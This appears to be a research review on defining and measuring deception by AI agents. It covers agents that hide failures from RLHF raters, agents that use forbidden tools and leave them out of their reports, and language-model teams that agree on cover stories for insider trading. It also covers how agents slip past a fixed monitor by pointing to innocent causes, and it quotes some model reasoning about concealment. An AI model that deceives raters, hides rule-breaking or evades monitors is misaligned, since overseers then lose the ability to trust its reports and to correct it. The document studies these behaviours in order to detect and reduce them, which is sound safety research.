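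Their worked examples give some reason to suspect this. In one, a charity worker never mentions that the charity has yet to help 100 children and has no dedicated team, and the conversation scores 0.25. Abdulhai and colleagues attribute the score to these omissions, but the donor already held both false beliefs before the conversation, so neither belief added to the score. It rose because the donor's estimated beliefs shifted on two other points. One was the charity's plan for a kitchen in Kenya, which the donor supposedly stopped believing in even though the worker had described it at length.

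In another example, giving up carbohydrates does boost energy, and a nutritionist makes a hedged remark about doing so. The patient's estimated belief about carbohydrates had already changed several messages earlier, after a remark about protein. At that point, the patient's estimated beliefs about what boosts energy were identical to the patient's preferences about what to do, so the estimating model may have confused the two.

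Twenty people rated 60 of the conversations, and belief misalignment correlated most strongly with their ratings, at 0.788. The next best measure, at 0.738, adds up every change in the listener's beliefs, whether towards the truth or away from it. (The 2025 paper calls this "deceptive regret", although it differs from the regret defined in 2024.) In one example, a seller who honestly corrects a buyer's mistakes gets a high score on this measure. It still did almost as well as belief misalignment, which suggests that the ratings partly reflect how much the conversation changed the listener's mind.

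Abdulhai and colleagues then used belief misalignment to train the smaller Llama model in the house task by multi-turn reinforcement learning, in which the reward depends on the whole conversation. Their most effective method was PPO.

| Model | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned Llama | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Llama trained on filtered dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Llama trained with PPO | 0.40 | 0.11 |

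The reported 77.6% reduction is the fall from 0.49 to 0.11. The percentage depends on where zero is set on the rescaled measure, but the change is large. Abdulhai and colleagues report no significant loss in task performance, although the average task reward was about a quarter lower. Imitating a filtered set of dialogues achieved much of the reduction with almost no loss of reward.

The same measure was both the training signal and the final score, so the result shows that PPO can reduce it. If the belief estimates contain errors like those in the examples, some of the improvement may come from messages that score well because of those errors. Having people rate conversations from before and after training would show how much more honest the model had become.

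### Comparing the listener with a deeper reasoner

A listener can also lose because it cannot model what the sender is doing. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) measures this loss by comparing the listener with one that reasons more levels deep. Its framework, ℵ-IPOMDP, extends a standard model of agents that hold beliefs about one another's beliefs. The letter ℵ (aleph) marks opponents outside the listener's model.

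An agent at level −1 follows a simple rule and does not model anyone else. An agent at level 0 assumes that others are at level −1 and infers which rule they follow. An agent at level 1 assumes that others are at level 0, so it can predict how its own actions will change their beliefs. Each agent can model only opponents below its own level.

One of their examples is a bargaining game with 12 rounds. In each round, the sender has one unit of money and offers part of it to the receiver. If the receiver accepts, they divide the money as offered, and if it refuses, both get nothing. The level-0 receiver believes there are two types of sender. Some make random offers regardless of refusals, so the receiver should accept any offer. The others start low and raise their offers after a refusal, so the receiver can earn more by refusing at first.

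A level-1 sender exploits this by posing as a random sender. It opens with a high offer, which a sender of the second sort would almost never make, so the receiver concludes that the offers are random. The sender then cuts its offers sharply. A random sender is equally likely to produce any sequence of offers, so the low offers do not alert the receiver, which continues to accept them. The sender keeps 40% to 70% more than the receiver expects.

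The receiver's regret is the difference between what it earns and what a level-2 receiver would earn. A level-2 receiver would recognise the sender's pretence and could refuse low offers to obtain better ones. It would see only the same offers, so this baseline excludes losses caused solely by information hidden from the receiver. The no-interaction baseline would be a poor choice here because a receiver that never met the sender would earn nothing, so even the lowest offer would look altruistic.

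A level-0 receiver cannot calculate what a level-2 receiver would do, so Alon and colleagues approximate its loss as the reward it expected minus the reward it got. If the receiver thinks the offers are random, it expects 0.5 per round, so an average reward of 0.2 is a loss of 0.3. This can understate the loss, because some senders posing as random would profit from any offer below 0.9, so a better bargainer might get more than 0.5 from them.

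The receiver can also use the shortfall to defend itself. It checks whether its total reward and the pattern of offers are plausible for any sender it can model. It tests the pattern by compressing the sequence of offers with the file-compression program gzip, since repetitive offers compress more than random ones. If no sender fits, it refuses every offer from then on. The level-1 sender takes the check into account, varying its offers and paying more to avoid triggering it. In one setting, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%.

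The receiver does not have to know how the sender is deceiving it, but it can mistake bad luck for deception. Twelve random offers total 6 on average, but less than 5 about one time in six. With strict settings, the receiver stopped dealing with senders that really were random and lost money as a result. Alon and colleagues note that a wrong prior about the sender can also set off the alarm.

Alon and colleagues define a policy as deceptive only if it causes the receiver a loss, the receiver finds a false type of sender at least as likely as the true one, and no other policy earns the sender more. In the bargaining game, the sender makes a high first offer because it plans its offers by simulating the receiver's beliefs. The receiver's calculation does not account for this planning, and Alon and colleagues acknowledge that the receiver cannot reason about the deceiver's intentions.

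### Naive and suspicious listeners

All these measures depend on how the listener interprets messages. Suppose every seller says a house has three bedrooms, whether it does or not, and buyers know this. A real buyer with a prior of 0.2 ignores the claim and stays at home. Sobel uses "puffery" for this kind of exaggeration, which is a lie but fools nobody. A naive listener, however, raises its probability to 0.69 and visits every house. It earns 3 at one house in five and loses 1 at each of the others, for an average of −0.2. An experimenter who measured regret with this listener would conclude that the sellers were deceptive, although the claims had not changed any real buyer's plans.

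An overly suspicious listener also distorts the measure. If Luca thinks that only 30% of Sam's statements are true, an honest "two bedrooms" raises Luca's probability for three from 0.2 to 0.37. Luca then visits the house, so Sam's honest statement gets a regret of 1. A simulation in the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2020) similarly found that strongly sceptical agents were prone to unintended deception. The forum post *formalizing deception 1*, which classifies observations by whether they lead to wrong decisions, notes that this kind of definition gives strange results when the listener's policy is unreasonable. The experimenter therefore has to fit the listener model to real listeners before using it to judge the speaker.

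### Bad luck, selective honesty and their causes

Even with a realistic listener, the 2024 formula can count bad luck as deception, because it averages over random messages and actions but holds the state of the world fixed. Suppose Sam truthfully reports the number of bathrooms in every house, and Luca's prior is again 0.2. Luca visits the houses with two bathrooms, half of which have enough bedrooms, and gains 1 on average from each visit. Since 32% of houses have two bathrooms, listening to Sam is worth 0.32 per house. Yet the formula gives Sam a regret of 1 at every house that turns out too small.

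Now suppose Sam mentions the two bathrooms only when the house has too few bedrooms, and Luca reads nothing into Sam's silence about the other houses. Luca's only mistakes are then wasted trips, which lose him an average of 0.16 per house. At any one of these houses, Sam's message and the regret are the same as before, so we can distinguish the selective Sam from the candid one only by averaging over many houses.

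Luca's average loss does not show how Sam acquired the habit. Sam may have learned that mentioning the bathrooms brings visitors to houses that would otherwise get no visits. Or Sam may be reading from listings that happen to give the number of bathrooms only for small houses. Luca loses 0.16 per house either way. If Sam were a trained agent, we could use the blind-listener control to distinguish these two explanations.

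## Language-model agents and raters who see part of the work

Luca could only decide whether to visit a house, but many language models learn from listeners whose opinion is the reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a rater compares two pieces of an agent's work, and training makes the agent more likely to produce the kind the rater prefers. If the agent runs commands on a computer or searches the web, the rater may see only a log or a final answer. The rater is then a listener who lacks some of the sender's information, and the agent gets more reward for making a good impression, whether or not that impression is accurate.

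### An installation that fails silently

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyze an agent that installs software. Installing a graphics driver earns a reward of 1. The agent can then stop, or try to install CUDA, a toolkit that needs the driver. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also discard the installation's error messages, so that a failure leaves no trace in the log. The rater dislikes this, so a hidden failure subtracts 6.

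If the log shows only the driver, the agent either stopped there, for a total of 1, or tried to install CUDA, failed, and discarded the error, for a total of −5. Suppose the rater thinks these are equally likely and so values the log at −2. Suppose also that half of all attempts to install CUDA succeed.

| After installing the driver, the agent | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
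| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and discards any error | 3 | 4.5 |

The rater's belief enters the model through the perceived value of a log,

Σ B(s | o) G(s),

where o is what the rater observed, s is a course of events that might have produced it, G(s) is the true value of those events, and B(s | o) is the probability the rater gives them. The rater prefers one log to another with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−βd)), where d is the difference in perceived value and β measures how consistently the rater follows it. With β = 1, the rater prefers a hidden failure to an openly logged one 88% of the time. A rater who knew what had happened would do so 27% of the time.

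Standard RLHF treats these choices as if the rater had seen everything, so it trains the agent to discard errors. With these payoffs, a more suspicious rater would prevent this, because discarding errors stops being worthwhile once the rater puts the probability of a hidden failure above 5/6.

The result depends on the model's assumption that B can be wrong. Lang and colleagues show that if the rater knew the agent's policy and reasoned perfectly, the perceived and true averages would be equal. A rater who knew that this agent always tries CUDA and discards errors would be certain that CUDA had failed if the log showed only the driver.

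### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues measure two kinds of error. The overestimation error is the average amount by which the rater overvalues the work, counting zero when the rater values it correctly or too low. The underestimation error is the average amount by which the rater undervalues the work, counting zero when the rater values it correctly or too highly. They then compare a policy with a reference policy, usually the one that is truly best.

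- A policy shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher overestimation error than the reference and a higher perceived value.
- A policy shows overjustification if it has a lower underestimation error than the reference and a lower true value.

Discarding errors is deceptive inflation. The rater overvalues each hidden failure by 3, and half the attempts fail, so the overestimation error is 1.5, compared with 0 for logging errors.

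Overjustification can arise if, for example, only one attempt in ten succeeds and the rater gives a hidden failure a probability of 0.9. The best policy is now to stop after the driver, but the rater values the resulting log at −4.4. The rater correctly values trying CUDA with full logging at −2.5 on average. RLHF therefore trains the agent to show that it isn't hiding anything by attempting an installation that will probably fail, which leaves the rater better informed but with worse work than if the agent had stopped after the driver.

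Assuming that the same events always produce the same observations, Lang and colleagues prove that if RLHF selects a worse policy over the truly best one, the worse policy must show at least one of these two faults. Perceived value minus true value equals the overestimation error minus the underestimation error. A policy that looks better than the best one but is worse has a larger gap between perceived and true value, so its overestimation error must be higher or its underestimation error lower.

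### Selected for looking good

RLHF selects policies whose work looks good to raters. Whether a policy has also learned to mislead raters depends on why it was easier to make the work look good than to do it well.

In the CUDA example, discarding errors was worthwhile only because the rater couldn't see them. A rater who saw them would value each policy at its true average, and training would favour logging errors by 3.5 to 3. The agent therefore learned to discard errors because of the effect on the rater. That effect is closer to concealment than to misdirection, since a log with only the driver leaves this rater undecided between the truth and an innocent explanation. A rater who gave a hidden failure a probability of only 0.1 would be confidently mistaken after the same command.

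In another example, the agent hides nothing. It has installed the programming language Python and can then try to install NumPy, an add-on that leaves no message when it installs successfully. Trying is worth 3 on average and stopping is worth 1. But stopping also leaves a silent log, and the rater, who is 90% sure that silence means success, values that log at 5.5, so the agent learns to stop. The rater trusted silence before the agent did anything, but the agent still learned to stop because of that trust. A rater who could inspect the computer would have taught it to install NumPy.

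So an agent can learn to mislead simply because training selects it for looking good. But the definition of deceptive inflation doesn't require that training rewarded the misleading behavior. An agent might do much better work than a mediocre reference policy and also, by chance, leave a few more failures unseen. Its perceived value and its overestimation error would both be higher than the reference policy's, so it would meet the definition even if the unseen failures added almost nothing to its reward.

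The definition also does not require the agent to take the rater into account. An agent might add the error-discarding instruction to every command out of habit, even when the rater sees everything.

One possible remedy is to tell the training algorithm what the rater believes. Lang and colleagues tried this in four cases and recovered the best policy in all but the CUDA example with even odds. In that example, a successful installation looks the same to the rater whether or not the agent asked for errors to be discarded, so the algorithm can't learn from the rater's choices how much the rater values each version.

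### Three tasks and a claim of nearly 100%

In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three small language models on tasks where the reward covered only part of what the agent did.

In the role-playing task, the agent plays a professional whose private work log records wrongdoing. For example, an accountant has deliberately miscalculated a client's tax returns to trigger an audit, and the client asks why the audit happened. A reward model, a network trained to imitate raters, scores the reply for helpfulness and safety.

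In SearchQA, the agent answers factual questions using web search and must say where each answer came from. It also has access to a tool called Insider Lookup, which returns the correct answer, but its instructions forbid using it. The reward depends only on whether the answer is correct. In WebShop, the agent buys a product to match a customer's request, and two forbidden tools make the choice easier. The reward depends on how well the product matches the request.

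Li and colleagues write that training for task success drove the deception rate to nearly 100% in all three tasks, but their detailed results support this only for the use of Insider Lookup. Each cell gives the figure before and after training.

| Model | Role-playing: deception | SearchQA: forbidden tool used | SearchQA: use not disclosed | WebShop: forbidden calls per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
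| Gemma 3 4B | 88.3% / 93.4% | 0.2% / 99.7% | 0.1% / 14.6% | 5.17 / 1.02 |
| Qwen3 4B | 80.9% / 76.7% | 0.9% / 99.9% | 0.1% / 7.4% | 1.52 / 1.05 |
| Qwen3 8B | 69.0% / 30.9% | 0.1% / 100.0% | 0.0% / 5.2% | 1.38 / 1.16 |

In role-playing, training lowered the rate for both Qwen models, and the share of the larger model's replies that contained a confession rose from 31% to 87%. In WebShop, the number of forbidden calls fell, but the trained agents still depended on the tools, since they almost never made a successful purchase without them.

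### What the rates count

Using a forbidden tool breaks a rule but doesn't by itself give anyone a false belief. The SearchQA agents exploited partial observability by gaining from something the reward did not register. After training, they used Insider Lookup in almost every episode and usually admitted it, leaving it out of their account of the source in only 5% to 15% of them.

Those omissions can't have raised the reward either, because it didn't depend on the stated source. They are more likely to be a side effect, perhaps of the requirement to cite between one and three documents. In a published example, the agent is asked whether two universities are in the same country. Its searches show that one is in Turkey and the other in the United States. It then consults Insider Lookup anyway, answers correctly, and cites only the searches. What it says about its sources is true but omits Insider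 Lookup. This would count toward the undisclosed rate in the same way as a claim that the searches had supplied an answer they did not contain.

The role-playing results distinguish more kinds of reply. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judged separately whether each reply confessed, made a materially false statement, put forward innocent causes as the main explanation, or softened the motive. A fifth figure combines these judgments. The judge's instructions exclude mere omissions from the count of false statements. Omissions are not counted separately, because a reply that never mentions the motive counts as softening it, as does one that falsely calls a deliberate act an accident.

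The separate figures for Qwen3 4B show why the distinction matters.

| Training | Confesses | False statement | Innocent causes | Softened motive | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 32.7% | 86.2% | 88.8% | 80.9% |
| Task reward | 4.0% | 23.0% | 77.5% | 82.8% | 76.7% |
| Task reward and fixed monitor | 0.0% | 0.8% | 95.3% | 43.8% | 80.0% |
| Task reward and learning monitor | 91.8% | 1.3% | 4.0% | 13.1% | 9.4% |

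The fixed monitor was a second model that penalised replies it judged deceptive. Under its supervision the agent almost stopped making false statements, but it never confessed and nearly always pointed to innocent causes. An experimenter who counted only false statements would have wrongly concluded that the monitor had solved the problem.

None of these figures measures what the client came to believe. The role-playing task also differs from the one Lang and colleagues describe, because the reward model has access to the private work log. Li and colleagues argue that the reward model may still miss a subtle evasion, but it would do so despite having the evidence.

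### A monitor that keeps learning

The last row of the table shows the method that Li and colleagues propose. A monitor reads everything the agent did and either makes an accusation or reports that it found no problem. An accusation must quote the agent's behaviour, quote the evidence against it, and explain the connection. A third model, the verifier, gives the accusation a score V between −1 and 1. The payoffs are

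monitor's payoff = V

agent's payoff = task reward − λV,

where λ sets the size of the penalty. In practice a negative V doesn't raise the agent's payoff, so the agent gains nothing from a false accusation. The monitor trains faster than the agent, so that it can keep up with new evasions. Li and colleagues prove that if the verifier makes no mistakes and the expected penalty exceeds whatever the agent gains from being misjudged, the agent is honest at equilibrium.

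The verifier first checks that the monitor's quotations appear word for word in the record. In a SearchQA experiment without this check, the verifier approved about half of the monitor's unfounded accusations, and the agent kept using Insider Lookup in nearly every episode.

With the full method, use of the forbidden tools fell to zero or almost zero in SearchQA and WebShop for all three models. In role-playing, the combined deception rate fell to between 6% and 9%, compared with 22% to 97% when the monitor kept the same form but was not trained. A smaller monitor, with 3 billion parameters, supervised Qwen3 8B as well as the usual one did.

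The method penalises both breaking the rule and hiding it, so the results can't show whether the agents would hide their tool use because somebody was reading. A further experiment could test this with two groups of SearchQA agents. The first group would lose reward whenever their stated source mentioned Insider Lookup, and nobody would read the second group's stated source. If undisclosed use rose only in the first group, those agents would have learned to hide it from a reader.

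### Plans to conceal

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which provides a kind of evidence that robots and boxers do not. In one role-playing transcript, a model acting as a personal shopper has chosen items that earn it secret commissions, and the client asks why they all come from one expensive brand. The model writes that it must respond "without revealing my past actions since he's unaware of them", then praises the brand's craftsmanship. The reasoning shows both what the model means to hide and that the client is unaware of it. Without such reasoning, tests of intention have to establish these things by changing the game.

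Agents in a team may also write such plans to one another. *When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used the same scenario as Shkolnikov, a secret tip about a merger. Seven language models played it alone and in teams of three, where one agent gathered information, one proposed a strategy, and one decided whether to trade and reported to the manager. The manager then asked whether they had known about the merger in advance.

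In one team, two agents told the others to deny everything, and one of them wrote that "outright lying is unavoidable here". The team then told the manager that the announcement had been a complete surprise. Another team agreed to say that it had traded only after the merger became public. An agent playing alone planned to conceal the tip by leaving it out of its report.

| | Single agents | Teams |
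|---|---|---|
| Traded on the tip | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Hid the tip in the report, if they traded | 90.8% | 91.4% |
| Kept hiding it when asked, if they had hidden it | 96.5% | 99.8% |
| Did all three | 31.0% | 62.2% |

Teams deceived the manager to the end twice as often as single agents, almost entirely because they traded on the tip more often. If teams had hidden it only at the single agents' rates, that rate would still have been 59.8%. A denial evidently did not require an agreed cover story, since single agents denied nearly as reliably as teams.

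A message between teammates can still be better evidence than private reasoning, because an experimenter can intervene on it. The experimenter could replace the message that proposes the cover story with a neutral one, leave everything else unchanged, and see how much the other agents' answers depended on the original. Lowe and colleagues used the same kind of intervention to measure the influence of messages.

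The models had no training in this scenario, so the transcripts cannot show that reward taught them to deceive. The rate of deception depended heavily on which of four sets of instructions the teams received. Teams deceived the manager to the end in 83% of runs when the instructions allowed deception in pursuit of the goal, and in 37% when the instructions told them to act lawfully and avoid deception.

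### Vague talk in Among Us

Hidden-role games give language models a constant reason to mislead. In Among Us, a few impostors try to kill the crewmates without being identified, and the players hold meetings to discuss whom to eject. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 text-based games of Among Us with copies of Llama 3.2 and used another language model to classify what the players said at meetings.

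Equivocation, meaning vague or noncommittal talk, made up 91.2% of the utterances classed as deceptive. False statements made up 2.2% and concealment 0.7%, while the remaining 6% were missing or could not be classified. Milkowski and Weninger suggest that training that penalises false statements may leave models inclined to be vague.

Vagueness is weak evidence of deception, though. Equivocation also dominated among the crewmates, who had no role to hide, so it may be largely how this model talks. It became more frequent in games with more ejections, which Milkowski and Weninger attribute to social pressure, but those games also tend to have more meetings, and so more talk of every kind. No type of deceptive speech reliably predicted who won. If vagueness didn't help the impostors, it doesn't count as functional deception, which requires that the deceiver benefit.

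Milkowski and Weninger also describe earlier work, including a 2025 study of *Among Us* by Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, in which models that reason at length were often better at deceiving than at detecting deception. They report similar findings for *Werewolf* and *Avalon*. The 2025 study rates deceivers on an Elo scale, which was designed to rank chess players by their results. As in *Hidden Agenda*, though, an impostor can win without giving anyone a false belief.

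### Neither necessary nor sufficient

An agent can misdirect without stating any aim. The red agents in Rescue the General earned a bonus for misleading others and wrote nothing. Language models can also mislead after reasoning that sounds honest. In two of the transcripts that Li and colleagues published, differently trained agents play a software engineer who deliberately left backdoors in a client's website, and the client asks why it was hacked. Both agents reason, in almost the same words, that they must be honest about their past actions and take responsibility. One then admits that it put the backdoors in intentionally, while the other says, with no sign of the change in its reasoning, that it did so inadvertently.

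Training may encourage this mismatch. The reward model in that task received the agents' reasoning as well as their replies, so honest-sounding reasoning could earn approval even when the reply was misleading. Another agent, trained to check its own reasoning, planned to give the client with the tax audit an honest answer "without revealing previous bad actions", and then marked this plan as safe.

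An agent's written plan to conceal something doesn't establish misdirection. If the agent carries out the plan by leaving information out, it may only have concealed that information. The listener may also already know the truth, or not believe the answer. The plan may also have had little effect on the answer. An experimenter could check this by deleting the plan, letting the model continue, and comparing the new answers with the old ones.

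Even if the plan produces the answer, it doesn't explain how the model came to make such plans. Training may have rewarded answers that fooled a rater, or the model may be continuing a familiar story about insider trading. Shkolnikov's version of the prompt, in which the manager has already seen the tip, would help separate these explanations. A model that responds to what the manager knows should give up the plan, while one that is following the story may still write that it has to keep the tip secret.

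## Two small games judged by every criterion

We know every payoff in the runner-and-guard game and the war game, so we can work out what each definition implies about the same behaviour and why the definitions disagree. When a language model hides something, by contrast, researchers usually have to infer both what it stood to gain and what its listener believed.

### Payoffs for the runner and the guard

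As before, each door is equally likely to hide the prize, and whoever wins the round earns 1. The runner now also earns 0.2 for stepping towards the prize, so it has a small reason to be honest. In the coin collector's version, the coin to the left is worth 0.3.

The naive guard follows the runner's step and tosses a coin if it sees none. Against this guard, the runner earns 0.2 by stepping towards the prize, 0.5 by waiting and 1 by stepping away. Training would therefore produce the misdirector. It would produce the hider only if the runner could not step away from the prize.

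The coin collector trained against a guard that could not see steps. When the prize was on the right, a step left earned it 0.3 and a step right only 0.2, so it learned to step left every time. It now faces the naive guard.

The mixer faces an equilibrium guard, which follows the step with probability f. A step towards the prize earns the runner 0.2 + (1 − f), and a step away earns f. In equilibrium f is 0.6, which makes the two equal. If f were lower, the runner would always step towards the prize, so the guard should always follow. If f were higher, the runner would always step away, so the guard should always go the other way. The guard will randomise only if the step gives no information about where the prize is, so the mixer steps left or right with equal probability wherever the prize is. Either step earns the mixer 0.6, more than the 0.5 from waiting.

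### The verdicts

In the table below, the first two columns of numbers give the probability of the truth after the listener has observed the sender, one using the sender's actual policy and the other using the listener's own model. This probability starts at 0.5 for the guards and 0.1 for the listener in the war game. Causal influence is the measure that Lowe and colleagues proposed for messages. The loss is relative to acting on the prior, as Abdulhai and colleagues suggested in 2024. The last column applies Ward and colleagues' 2023 definition.

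| Sender and listener | Truth, by actual policy | Truth, by listener's model | Causal influence | Listener's loss | 2023 definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hider, naive guard | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | Deception in 50% of rounds |
| Coin collector, naive guard, prize right | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 1/2 | No deception |
| Coin collector, naive guard, prize left | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | −1/2 | No deception |
| Misdirector, naive guard | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 1/2 | Deception in every round |
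| Mixer, equilibrium guard | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0 | Deception in 30% of rounds |
| Weak sender, war game | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | Deception in every round |

The figures of 0.1 and 0.9 come from assuming that the naive guard expects honest steps 90% of the time. Given the true door, the guard assigns a false step a probability of 0.1, while the average over both doors is 0.5. The ratio ρ from the hidden-role game is therefore 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2, which lowers the guard's belief in the true door from 0.5 to 0.1. An honest step has a ratio of 1.8 and raises that belief to 0.9.

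### Two models of the misdirector

Under the misdirector's actual policy, each step is a perfect clue that carries one bit of information. The first two columns disagree because the naive guard has the wrong model and draws the opposite conclusion from each clue. It loses every round, whereas it would have won half of them by guessing, so its loss relative to guessing is 1/2.

A recent experiment shows how this can mislead researchers. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had copies of a language model play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and send each other messages between rounds. Messages from the copies instructed to deceive carried only 0.02 bits of information about their next move, compared with about 0.5 bits for the others, and the researchers treat a value near zero as a sign of lying. But by that standard the misdirector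 would count as exceptionally honest. The deceptive copies scored low because they promised to cooperate before most of their moves, including 89% of their defections and 75% of their cooperative moves, which is close to pooling. They also broke 84% of their promises to cooperate, which is better evidence of lying because this count relies on what the words ordinarily mean.

Causal influence gives the misdirector zero for a different reason. The measure is always zero for a sender with only one possible action, and once the prize is in place, the misdirector has only one possible step. The mixer can step either way and scores 0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8, or about 0.02. The mixer, whose steps reveal nothing, is therefore the only runner with a positive score. If we instead weight left and right steps equally, whatever the runner's policy, the score with the naive guard is ln 2, or about 0.69,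 whether or not the runner misleads it.

### The coin collector's zero average

When the prize is on the right, the coin collector leads the naive guard to the wrong door, which lowers the guard's payoff by 1/2. The same behavior raises the guard's payoff by 1/2 when the prize is on the left. The guard wins half the rounds overall, as it would by guessing.

The guard's beliefs still get worse. Its surprise, −ln(probability given to the true door), is 0.69 before the coin collector steps left. Afterwards it is 2.30 when the prize is on the right and 0.11 when it is on the left, for an average of 1.20. The guard is 90% confident but right only half the time. This overconfidence doesn't lower its payoff when it can only choose between two doors, but it would with other choices. If the guard could also go home for a certain 0.6, it would do that when it saw no step. After seeing the step, it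 would go to the left door and earn 0.5 on average, so the step would lower its payoff by 0.1 per round.

The intention test does not count the coin collector as deceptive, even when the guard goes to the wrong door. If the guard were certain to go there anyway, the runner would still step left, because that would earn it 1.3 and an honest step right would earn 1.2. The misdirector would switch to an honest step, which would then earn it 1.2 instead of 1. McWhirter's definition, which compares the sender's actual policy with the listener's model of it, would count the coin collector's step as deception when the prize is on the right. The runner's policy then implies a probability of 0.5 for the true door, but the guard gives it 0.1, and the runner gains from this mistake at the guard's expense. The definition has no condition about why the runner acquired the habit of stepping left.

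### No loss, but still deception?

Neither the hider nor the mixer changes its guard's probabilities or leaves it worse off than guessing would, but both count as deception under the 2023 definition. If the guard were certain to pick the wrong door, the hider would step towards the prize for the extra 0.2, so it waits in order to influence the guard. The guard tosses a coin and picks the wrong door half the time, and under the definition it then counts as believing that the prize is there.

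The mixer steps away from the prize in half the rounds, and the guard follows in 60% of those, or 30% of all rounds. The guard is also wrong in another 20% of all rounds, when the mixer steps towards the prize and the guard goes the other way. An honest runner would have taken the same step in those rounds, so we can't attribute the guard's mistake to a wish to mislead. The flaw that Ward and colleagues corrected in 2024 makes no difference here, since the runner does best when the guard goes to the wrong door and can influence whether that happens.

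A guard that knew where the prize was would win every round, so by that baseline the guard loses an average of 1/2 against the hider and 1/2 against the mixer. Alon and colleagues instead compare the victim with a listener that understands the sender's strategy but sees no more than the victim does. Such a guard would beat the misdirector every time by going the other way, which raises the naive guard's loss against the misdirector from 1/2 to 1. It could do no better than guess against the other three, so the naive guard's loss against them is zero. Of these baselines, this one best separates a guard that was fooled from one that only lacked information.

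### The weak sender

In the war game, 10% of senders are weak, every sender defends, and the listener holds back. Seeing a sender defend leaves the probability that it is weak at 0.1. The information about the true state is log₂ 0.1 − log₂ 0.1 = 0, so by Skyrms's definition there is no misinformation. His payoff conditions do hold. The weak sender earns 2 and the listener earns 0. If the listener knew the sender was weak, the sender would earn at most 1 and the listener would earn 1. The game therefore fails his test for deception only because the listener's probabilities do not change.

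The listener also does no worse than if it acted on its prior, since it holds back and earns 0.9 on average either way. The weak sender counts as deceptive under the 2023 definition because the definition compares it with an honest sender and treats a listener that holds back as certain that the sender is strong.

The 2022 definition from Ward and colleagues leads to a similar conclusion. It tests whether the listener would act differently if the sender adopted some worse policy. The honest policy earns the sender 2.8 on average, compared with 2.9 for always defending, and it would lead the listener to attack the weak senders. An informed listener would attack them whatever they did. The definition applies only at equilibrium, so it doesn't cover the three runners that face a naive guard.

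Most of this disagreement disappears if we change the starting probability. Suppose 60% of senders are weak. Without any signal, the listener would now attack. At equilibrium, strong senders defend, weak senders defend with probability 2/3, and the listener attacks all senders that retreat and half of those that defend. A weak sender then earns 1 on average whether it defends or retreats. After a defence, the probability that the sender is weak is

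(0.6 × 2/3) / (0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4) = 0.5.

When a weak sender defends, the probability the listener assigns to the truth falls from 0.6 to 0.5, which is misinformation by any measure. The listener earns 2/3 on average against weak senders and would have earned 1 by acting on its prior, so it loses 1/3. Under the intention test, a weak sender that defends and escapes attack still counts as deceptive. The sender changes the listener's mind in this version, whereas in the original it only had to avoid revealing that it was weak.

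### A test for a trained policy

These criteria fail in different ways, so an experimenter can combine them using the five-step procedure below. An agent should count as having learned misdirection only if the results of the steps are consistent with each other.

The experimenter estimates the probability that the real listener assigns to the truth before and after the signal. Without this measurement, the experimenter could mistake a pattern in the sender's behaviour, or a win for the sender, for a false belief in the listener. The direction of the change matters as well as its size, because an honest step and a false one both move the naive guard's belief by 0.4, but in opposite directions.

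With a neural network, the experimenter may have to read the belief from its internal activity. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) uses linear probes, simple formulas that estimate a hidden fact from the activity that feeds into a model's choice of action. This separates what a model has inferred from how it acts on the inference. A more powerful probe might compute the answer itself instead of reading what the model had computed. Even a linear probe could mislead if the experimenter trained it to find the prize in rounds with the misdirector. It would learn to place the prize on the right whenever the guard had seen a step left, and would give the true location even when the guard believed the opposite. The experimenter should therefore train the probe on rounds with honest runners and then apply it to rounds with the suspect.

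In the **signal-blocking test**, the experimenter hides or replaces the signal while keeping both policies fixed. If the listener's error remains, the signal did not cause it. Hiding the misdirector's step lets the naive guard win half the rounds instead of none. In the original war game, hiding the sender's action changes nothing, because the listener holds back anyway.

How the signal is blocked matters. *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (2025) replaced the messages between trained agents with zeros. The success rate fell from 89.4% to 88.6% when the agents could see everything, and from 31.89% to 30.26% when they could not. The paper takes the first drop as confirmation that the agents were using the messages, but drops this small could easily come from the unfamiliar zeros, the problem Lowe and colleagues warned about.

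*Decentralized Master-Mind* (2026), a study of agents finding paths around each other, uses a better replacement, shuffling the messages among the agents so that each still receives messages of a familiar form. Shuffling the misdirector's steps between rounds would also turn them into noise. Shuffling would not change the coin collector's steps, which are all the same, so in that case the experimenter has to hide the step and use a guard that has also trained on rounds without a step.

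The experimenter now tells the listener the hidden fact and leaves the signal in place. An informed guard goes to the prize whatever the runner does. If a signal still changed an informed listener's behaviour, it would be working at least partly by some means other than deception about that fact, such as triggering a reflex.

The experimenter can also tell the sender that the listener's knowledge has changed. In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models in a game where one agent knows which room is deadly and can warn the others or keep quiet. When the experimenters told all the agents that one of them knew, deception fell sharply in six of the eight models. The other agents still didn't know which room to avoid, but they now had reason to be suspicious of silence. Telling the informed agent that the room was permanently fatal changed the behavior of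 only one model. Most of the models evidently responded more to what the other agents knew about them than to how much harm their silence could do.

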